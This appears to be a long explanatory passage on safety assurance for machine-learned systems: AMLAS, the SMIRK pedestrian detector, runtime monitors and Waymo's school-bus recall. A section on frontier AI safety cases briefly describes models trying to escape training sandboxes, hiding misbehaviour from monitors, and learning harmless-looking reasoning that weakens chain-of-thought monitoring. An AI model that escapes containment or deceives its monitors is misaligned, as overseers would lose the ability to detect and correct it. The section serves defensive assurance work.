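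Testing can't show whether the requirements in stage 2 are the right ones. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a stop-sign detector. It has to find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They turn all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is a combined score for finding, classifying and locating objects, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. Paterson and colleagues accept that the team must show that 0.90 guarantees all three, because without that evidence a detector could pass every test and still miss too many signs.

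### Verifying the model on unseen data

AMLAS uses three separate data sets. Developers build the model with the first and compare candidate models on the second. The third, the verification data, is for the final test. Hawkins and colleagues want developers kept away from it, because developers who saw it might tune the model to those particular samples instead of improving it in general. The team also has to document how it kept developers from seeing the verification data.

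The verification data must be accurate and relevant to the operating conditions, but Paterson and colleagues do not require them to be balanced or complete. They expect testers to choose realistic cases that are likely to make the model fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. If there are no photographs of such cases, testers may alter other photographs to create them.

This advice suits a search for weaknesses, but the team then has to reweight the failure rate or measure it on a separate random sample, as explained in the previous section. Otherwise, the team will usually overestimate the rate and may reject a good model.

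The results must also show which conditions the tests covered. In the stop-sign example, the six conditions (rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign) have 1,728 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues list neuron coverage, as measured by tools such as DeepXplore, as possible evidence of this coverage. But later experiments found little connection between neuron coverage and test quality, so a count of the combinations tested is better evidence.

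The verification template breaks the claim "the model meets this safety requirement" into parts:

- The people who verified the model worked independently of those who developed it.
- The model meets the requirement on the test data, which in turn needs three claims:
  - The test results show it.
  - The test data are good enough to check what the requirement is meant to achieve.
  - The test platform is similar enough to the one on which the system will run.
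- Where the team uses formal verification, a mathematical proof shows that the model has certain properties.

A team can use testing, proof or both, although proofs cover only narrow properties. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof about tiny pixel changes is little evidence of how a model will perform in rain. Their guidance doesn't develop the claim about the test platform further. This may be the hardest claim to support when tests run in a simulator, and each team has to work out for itself how to do so.

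### A short argument for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a company wants to put a system like SMIRK into real cars. A separate team uses a simulator to generate 3,000 independent scenes, in proportion to how often such scenes occur on the road, and takes one image from each. A program compares the detector's boxes with the simulator's records and finds 150 misses. These numbers are invented, but the requirements are SMIRK's:

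1. *Hazard:* the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in its path.
2. *System requirement:* the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. *Model requirement:* the detector misses no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
4. *Claim from the tests:* with 95 per cent confidence, the detector misses at most about 5.7 per cent.
5. *Evidence:* 150 misses in 3,000 images, and a record of how the team made and judged the tests.

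The step from the system requirement to the model requirement needs its own justification. At 70 km/h, under the assumptions used earlier, the car needs about 33 metres to stop. At ten images a second, the camera takes about eight images as the car approaches a pedestrian from 50 metres away to 33. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 7 per cent of images meets the model requirement. If the misses were random, it would miss the pedestrian in all eight images less than once in a billion encounters. If it always missed the same 7 per cent of pedestrians, the car would fail to brake for one pedestrian in 14.

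SMIRK's requirement on runs of five images closes most of this gap. It allows at most 1 per cent of runs to fail, and every run showing a pedestrian whom the detector never finds will fail. If all pedestrians appear in about the same number of runs, the detector can entirely miss at most about 1 per cent of them.

The hazard analysis also relies on the driver, who can brake if the system doesn't. Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system too much. Tests of the detector provide no evidence about whether drivers will stay alert.

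Automation adds five assumptions to the step from the evidence to the claim. The last column shows how wrong each assumption could be, if the other four hold, before the upper limit rises from 5.7 per cent to above 7 per cent.

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are valid | People inspect a random sample of the images | More than 19% of the images are unrealistically easy and the detector never fails on them |
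| Coverage is adequate | A list of conditions from traffic and accident records, compared with those in the tests | More than 1.4% of real encounters are of a kind the tests lack and the detector always misses |
| The oracle's error is known | People label a random sample of its verdicts, including passes | The oracle overlooks more than 19% of misses |
| The simulator is realistic | The team stages some of the same scenes on a test track and compares the results | The miss rate is over 23% higher on real images |
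| The generator is independent of training | Different people, pedestrian models and source data, with a record of who had access | The miss rate is over 23% higher on truly new tests |

Coverage is the weakest point of the safety argument. If the test generator leaves out one kind of pedestrian that appears in about one in 70 encounters, that gap would be enough to make the claim false, and more tests from the same generator wouldn't reveal it.

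Errors that are harmless separately can also add up. If the oracle overlooks 10 per cent of misses, the limit rises to 6.3 per cent. If the miss rate is 15 per cent higher on real images, the limit rises to 6.6 per cent. With both errors, it reaches 7.3 per cent, and the detector no longer meets its requirement. A team should therefore calculate the combined effect instead of checking that each assumption is roughly right.

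### The published case for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published their whole safety case, along with the software and about 185 GB of images, which lets readers check how independent the tests were. They conclude that they have enough evidence that the machine-learned component is safe within its narrow operating conditions.

The simulator offers eight human figures. The team used three to develop the detector, two others for internal tests and the remaining three for verification. The verification figures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Engineers from Infotiv led the verification, while another company, Semcon, led model development.

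Each figure performs the same 616 movements, with the same speeds, angles and distances. The 1,848 verification scenarios therefore show three new figures doing exactly what the training figures did, in the same simulator and with the camera on a parked car. This is reasonable evidence for SMIRK, whose operating conditions include only those eight figures and a similar road. It would be weak evidence for a real car, because the thousands of verification images show only three new pedestrians.

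The team also reported results for separate groups, such as running, distant, male and female pedestrians, partly to check that the detector is fair. However, the verification data contain only one female figure. If the detector did worse on her, nobody could tell from these data whether the cause was her sex or her clothes.

The driving scenarios for the whole system are less independent than the verification data. Of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, 12 use a pedestrian figure from the verification data, 9 use one from the internal tests, and 4 use a male figure from the training data. These scenarios can still show that the radar, detector and brakes work together, but the 4 with the training figure provide little evidence that the detector can recognise someone new.

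Evidence on ghost braking is thinner, even though the driver can't counteract this hazard. The verification data contain 40 scenarios with cubes or pyramids. If the car braked in none of them, and the scenarios were independent, the true rate of ghost braking for such shapes could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues report as a main lesson that synthetic data are particularly limited as a source of non-pedestrian examples.

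In the finished SMIRK system, a second network rejects images that look unlike the training data, and once it has rejected an object, the system ignores that object for good. This rule helps to prevent ghost braking, but it creates another gap between the detector's results and the car's behaviour. If the network wrongly rejects 1 per cent of pedestrians on the first image, the car will not brake for them, however well the detector performs on later images. The detector's miss rate doesn't include these cases. The team switched the check off within 10 metres because its results there were very unreliable.

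Some of the evidence doesn't come from tests at all. Reviewers from the participating organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification separately before comparing what they had found. The team used the overlap to estimate how many problems remained. If one reviewer finds $n_1$ problems, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

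If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. The method assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Subtle problems are harder to find, so the true number is probably higher.

### Finding failures and supporting a claim

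Generated tests can help a team find failures to repair, or support a claim about the failures that remain. A search for failures should focus on situations where the model is likely to go wrong, and the developers need to see the results. Tests that support a claim should represent the operating conditions, and the developers should not see these tests beforehand.

Borg and colleagues based their safety evidence on systematic combinations of conditions and proposed adding search methods later to locate weaknesses and guide changes. A search that finds no crash is still some evidence of safety, especially if the same method finds most deliberately planted faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

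Using the same tests to repair a model and to estimate how often it fails weakens the safety claim. Suppose the detector fails 300 of 3,000 tests and the developers retrain it on those 300 images. Because a network can memorise images, it may then pass nearly all 3,000 tests but do barely better on new images. The second result shows that the repair worked on the known failures, but developers can no longer use these tests to estimate how common unknown failures are.

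The tests can lose value even if nobody trains on them. If the team tries several versions and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Feedback from failed verification has a similar effect. Developers need some information to repair the model, but the verification team can limit the effect by reporting the condition that failed ("children beyond 30 metres") instead of sharing the images. The verification team should then test the next version on new data.

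Generating new tests takes less work than collecting photographs, but tests from the same generator share the same gaps. If the generator always draws fog with one formula, a detector trained on its foggy images may learn to handle that fog and still fail in real fog. The final tests should therefore include some from another source, such as a second simulator or a test track.

### What standards and regulators require

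AMLAS is guidance, and following it doesn't by itself satisfy a regulator. Borg and colleagues combined it with ISO 21448, a car safety standard that was then a draft and was published in 2022. The standard covers hazards that arise even when no part is broken, such as poor camera performance in glare. A team first tests known hazardous scenarios and then looks for unknown ones. These two steps roughly correspond to testing to support a claim and testing to find failures.

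The newer documents differ in purpose and legal weight:

| Document | Status | Main relevance to automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO issues faster than a full standard | An assurance argument for the AI component, with evidence on its data, its tests and the development tools |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on testing AI systems | Published in 2025 as a technical specification | Applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on risk |
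| EASA guidance, for aviation in the European Union | Second concept paper published in 2024; a formal proposal went to consultation in November 2025 | Separate training and test data, and evidence that the data represent the operating conditions |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Third edition published in 2023 | A safety case with independent assessment, including an argument for relying on the tools |

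These documents leave the number of tests and the acceptable failure rate largely to the developer, who has to justify both. EASA's concept paper and consultation proposal are not themselves binding. UL 4600 is meant for products that operate without a human driver, so it doesn't fit a driver-assistance system like SMIRK. The documents also change often, so a team has to check which edition applies to its product.

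ISO 26262, the car industry's general safety standard, requires teams to ask whether a faulty testing tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely somebody is to notice. A test generator that sometimes crashes needs little attention because the crash is obvious, but a learned oracle that passes real failures needs much more because people rarely look at passes. The team would have to either show that the oracle is reliable enough, for instance by measuring its errors on labelled examples, or add a second check to catch its errors.

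### Safety cases for frontier AI

AMLAS was designed mainly for models fully trained on labelled data before use, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their main concern. Safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are newer, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the debate about them nascent in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

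According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three parts: training the model to act as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. One way to turn these into an argument is to split the probability of harm:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{escape})$$

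Automated tests could support each factor. Behavioural audits give evidence about attempts. For containment, OpenAI suggests having saved versions of the model try to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it trains. A developer could test the monitoring by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch. But the last factor concerns models that have already escaped. Such models may also be better at hiding, so a monitor that catches 99 per cent of clumsy misbehaviour may catch far less of theirs.

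A training run also differs from SMIRK's case because the model keeps changing. Test results for one version may not apply to a later one, so the argument has to rely on repeated tests and on the ability to stop the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, says a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Two of the guidelines protect the independence of the tests. The programs that grade the model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write it, and monitors that read the reasoning would become much less useful. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects. Otherwise, a misaligned model used as a grader could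 distort the evidence for every model it had assessed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside the training system. If they fail, that is useful evidence about models of similar ability, but weaker evidence about a more capable model still in training. These are the company's own claims, and outsiders can judge a safety case properly only if they can examine its argument and evidence, as they can with SMIRK.

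### Does a safety case encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence to the contrary. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

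Automation can make this worse by producing thousands of passed tests that look impressive but all depend on the same wrong assumption. Incentives matter too. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines require several senior managers to review the safety case, and each can veto the run. The managers responsible for the run are also judged on the safety case in their performance reviews. The vetoes help, but the reviewers named in the report, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, all work for the company that wants the run to succeed.

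A team can write into its safety case the reasons why a claim might be false, which safety researchers call defeaters. For each one, the team records what test result would show that the doubt is justified, runs the test and keeps the result, even if the doubt remains. A reviewer can then see what the team tried to disprove as well as what it confirmed.

One doubt about SMIRK would be that the second network wrongly rejects pedestrians on the first image and so prevents the car from braking. The team could run 300 independent encounters with pedestrians and count such rejections. If there were none, the rate would be below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the safety case should state that remaining risk. If there were several, the team would have to change the rule and test it again on new encounters.

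Recording doubts doesn't remove the bias completely, because a team can choose to list only the doubts it expects to answer. People outside the project can help by writing some of them. Automated searches can also help, because they sometimes find failures nobody had thought of, and each one raises a doubt about a claim the team had considered settled.

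## How is the argument kept true after deployment?

A safety case describes one version of a system in the conditions its makers expected. After release, the conditions, the software or the requirement may change, which can make the argument false even if it was correct at release.

The operational profile often changes first. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 4 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary light and 30 per cent in low sun. If low sun accounts for 4 per cent of encounters, the overall miss rate is about 5 per cent, within SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent. If low sun accounts for 20 per cent of encounters in a northern winter, the same detector misses 9.2 per cent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this a covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same.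 Wear can also cause a covariate shift, for example when a loose mounting makes the camera vibrate.

New kinds of input are a separate problem. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's operating conditions and means that the car is in the wrong place. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may hardly include it, so the developers have a gap to fill.

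Software updates can introduce new failures, and the pass criterion can go out of date. If a company decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, its old reference boxes leave them out, so a detector that misses every scooter rider would still pass all the old tests.

### Monitoring without a right answer

A runtime monitor watches the deployed model and classifies each input or output as pass (trusted) or fail (not trusted). New inputs, such as an image the camera has just taken, have no labels, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of trouble. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that compare the input with the training data, and monitors that look for signs of error in the model's internal values or output.

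Comparing the input with the training data is out-of-distribution detection. Dario and colleagues built a simple version for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

1. *Score.* The program measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges.
2. *Threshold.* From the training images, it works out a normal range for each property that leaves out only the most extreme values, such as the outer 1 per cent.
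3. *Response.* It rejects a new image if any of the four values is outside its range.

The system then needs a safe way to carry on without that image, such as slowing down, relying on another sensor or handing control to a person.

The threshold sets the balance between missed failures and false alarms. Suppose a detector is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and a monitor gives these invented results:

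| Threshold | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 5 | 285 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Lenient | 10 | 40 | 10 |

At ten images a second, the medium threshold rejects a correct answer about once a second, and even the lenient one does so every ten seconds. If the car braked at each rejection, it would be undriveable. The system could wait for five rejections in a row before braking, but this takes half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 10 metres.

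### How well do monitors work?

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not trained on. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that wasn't there. The figures below are percentages of all images. The last column shows how many wrong images a program would reject on average by picking the same number of images at random.

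| Monitor | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft's position and attitude | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Image appearance | 16.1 | 15.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Network's internal values | 16.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors roughly halved the number of wrong images that the system accepted, but mostly by rejecting 41 per cent of all images. Of the accepted images, 17.7 per cent were still wrong, compared with 20.2 per cent without a monitor. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

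The appearance monitor should do better on unusual images, and sometimes it did. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog, it rejected nearly all the images, even though the network got two-thirds of all the images right. But with a medium "frosted" blur, the network's errors almost doubled, to 38.6 per cent of images, while the monitor rejected 19.4 per cent, about the same share as without the blur. Its four measurements apparently don't detect this kind of damage.

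A monitor can also learn to predict the detector's failures directly. The detector's confidence alone can't reveal missed objects, as *TRIM* (2026) also notes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the image produced by DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two don't match.

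They set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would reject 5 per cent of the familiar images in which the detector had found everyone. The table gives the share of people that the detector found in the images the monitor accepted:

| Images | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of photograph | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds, including weather, sketches and paintings | 29.1% | 34.2% |

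The gain on familiar photographs is large, although part of it may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is more likely to miss somebody. The monitor helped much less on unfamiliar images, where a monitor is most needed. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor reaches 85 per cent on new kinds of image too, but their results contradict this.

Three general out-of-distribution detectors did little better than chance on the familiar photographs. Given one image with a missed person and one without, they ranked the first as riskier only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the learned monitor. Unfamiliar images are often not the ones that the person detector gets wrong, so a safety case can't assume that a method for detecting one kind also detects the other.

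### Evidence for the monitor itself

If a safety case relies on a monitor to catch the detector's misses, the monitor becomes part of the safety argument and needs its own requirements and tests. The remaining risk is

$$P(\text{miss without alarm}) = P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{miss})$$

If a model misses 7 per cent of pedestrians and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those misses, 0.7 per cent of pedestrians go undetected without an alarm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of misses, a tester needs 29 independent misses, all of which the monitor catches. Collecting them takes about 415 pedestrians. Showing with the same confidence that the monitor catches at least 99 per cent takes 299 misses, again all caught, and about 4,300 pedestrians.

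These numbers are manageable, but they apply only to the kinds of miss in the sample. The monitor is partly meant for situations that nobody foresaw, which no test set can represent fairly. A tester can at least build the monitor without any examples of some known condition, such as snow, and then check whether it raises an alarm when it meets that condition.

The argument also needs evidence about false alarms, because they can lead to ghost braking, and about the response to an alarm, particularly if it depends on a person.

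### A failure around school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo gives its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

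The cars already had a long-standing feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It didn't cause this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off.

On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed the extended arm. Waymo recognised only later that this was the first known case.

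NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, far too much for people to review. Even a program that raised only one false alarm per thousand miles would produce 2,000 a week, so it has to rank and group events before an engineer looks at them. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing school buses and found the cause.

The recall report doesn't describe Waymo's simulations, but the usual method is to rebuild the scene from the car's log, including the positions and movements of everyone nearby. The team should first run the faulty software in it. If the simulated car stays put, the reconstruction lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the corrected software wouldn't show that the fix works.

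A program can then vary the gap to the bus, the number of lanes, the traffic behind and the state of the lights. Because the car had moved to avoid blocking others, a useful metamorphic relation is that adding a queue of vehicles must not make it pass the extended arm. The tests also need cases in which the car should move, such as after the bus retracts its arm, because otherwise a car that stayed stopped would pass every test.

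*Retesting.* Waymo decided on an urgent fix on 30 October, validated it, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The rollout began 44 days after the first known event, and the fleet would have driven over 12 million miles in that time. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

The revised claim, taken from the recall report, is that the new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This addresses one cause of the hazard, so it doesn't establish that the cars will stay stopped for school buses in general, and further violations followed.

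One of them took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car stopped and contacted a remote assistant to check whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Testing only the corrected software could not have revealed this error, because the human assistant made it.

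### Waymo's learned Critic

Waymo describes a general version of this loop in two company posts. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model, called the Critic, that searches driving logs for poor driving. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and trains the driving model on it. The new version then drives in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone, and a safety review determines whether it is released. Waymo can also turn recorded scenes into simulated ones with different weather or times of day.

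Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Reports from riders and local communities are also part of the process and can reveal failures that the Critic misses.

Waymo argues that without a strong Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share a mistake, such as misreading a stop arm. Using the Critic both to find a problem and to confirm the fix doesn't guard against shared mistakes. Neither post gives the Critic's miss rate or false-alarm rate, so an outsider can't tell how serious this risk is.

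### Retesting an updated model

Old test results describe the old model. If both versions answer the same inputs, their failure rates are related by

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} + P(\text{new wrong, old right}) - P(\text{new right, old wrong})$$

Suppose the old detector missed 70 of 1,000 pedestrians. The new one finds 50 of those but misses 40 that the old one found, so it misses 60 in total. Despite missing fewer pedestrians overall, the new version may be more dangerous if most of those 40 are children.

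This relation also reduces the labelling needed. When both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements can change the failure rate. A team could run both versions on 30,000 recent images from the road and have people label only the ones where the answers differ. For a whole driving system, recordings are not enough, and the team has to simulate both versions.

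After an update, a team should rerun every scenario built from a field failure and measure the failure rate again on a fresh sample of current use. It also has to recheck any monitor that reads the network's internal values, since retraining can change what those values mean, and test the unchanged parts that use the model's output. Waymo's feature for priority vehicles, for example, was unchanged but became unsafe when the predictions it relied on changed.

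According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before each safety-relevant software update, new area or new type of vehicle. The post appeared two months before the August release. If Waymo treated that release as safety-relevant, this review did not detect the fault.

### Connecting claims to live data

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that a team updates with measurements from operation. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes how engineers attach safety performance indicators to individual claims so they can check whether the assumptions still hold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats a violated indicator as a signal to revise the argument before the risk becomes unreasonable.

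Suppose a company claims that its cars wrongly pass fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses, and the fleet meets 5,000 of them a week. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, three or more violations would occur in a given week only 1.4 per cent of the time, so three is a reasonable weekly alarm level. But over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 53 per cent, so the team should also look at longer periods. This indicator counts only detected violations, so if the Critic or the police miss half of them, the claim can look true when it is false.

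Herd and colleagues note that runtime monitors typically report only whether something has violated a constraint. An alarm therefore doesn't show how much confidence the claim still deserves. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier work that goes further by using counts from operation to update a Bayesian estimate and carrying the new probability through to the higher claims.

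In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) update confidence before any failure occurs. For a car that parks itself, they trace the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to conditions such as rain, fog and poor light. A probabilistic model then uses sensor readings of these conditions to estimate how far to trust the obstacle detector at that moment. This is useful for conditions that engineers have identified in advance, but it would probably not have helped in Austin on 12 January, when the weather was clear and the road was dry.

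### Does it work in practice?

The evidence for runtime monitors comes mostly from experiments on stored images, and the work on dynamic safety cases is largely proposed methods and case studies. Waymo's record is the most substantial evidence from real operation. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from monitoring and retesting, because there is no comparable fleet without them. Waymo's cars also passed school buses illegally, despite their good overall record.

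The school-bus case shows that field monitoring can find a fault and trace it to an update within weeks. It is disputed whether the repair removed the hazard. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations had come after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a record of how the cars behaved at every school bus they met.
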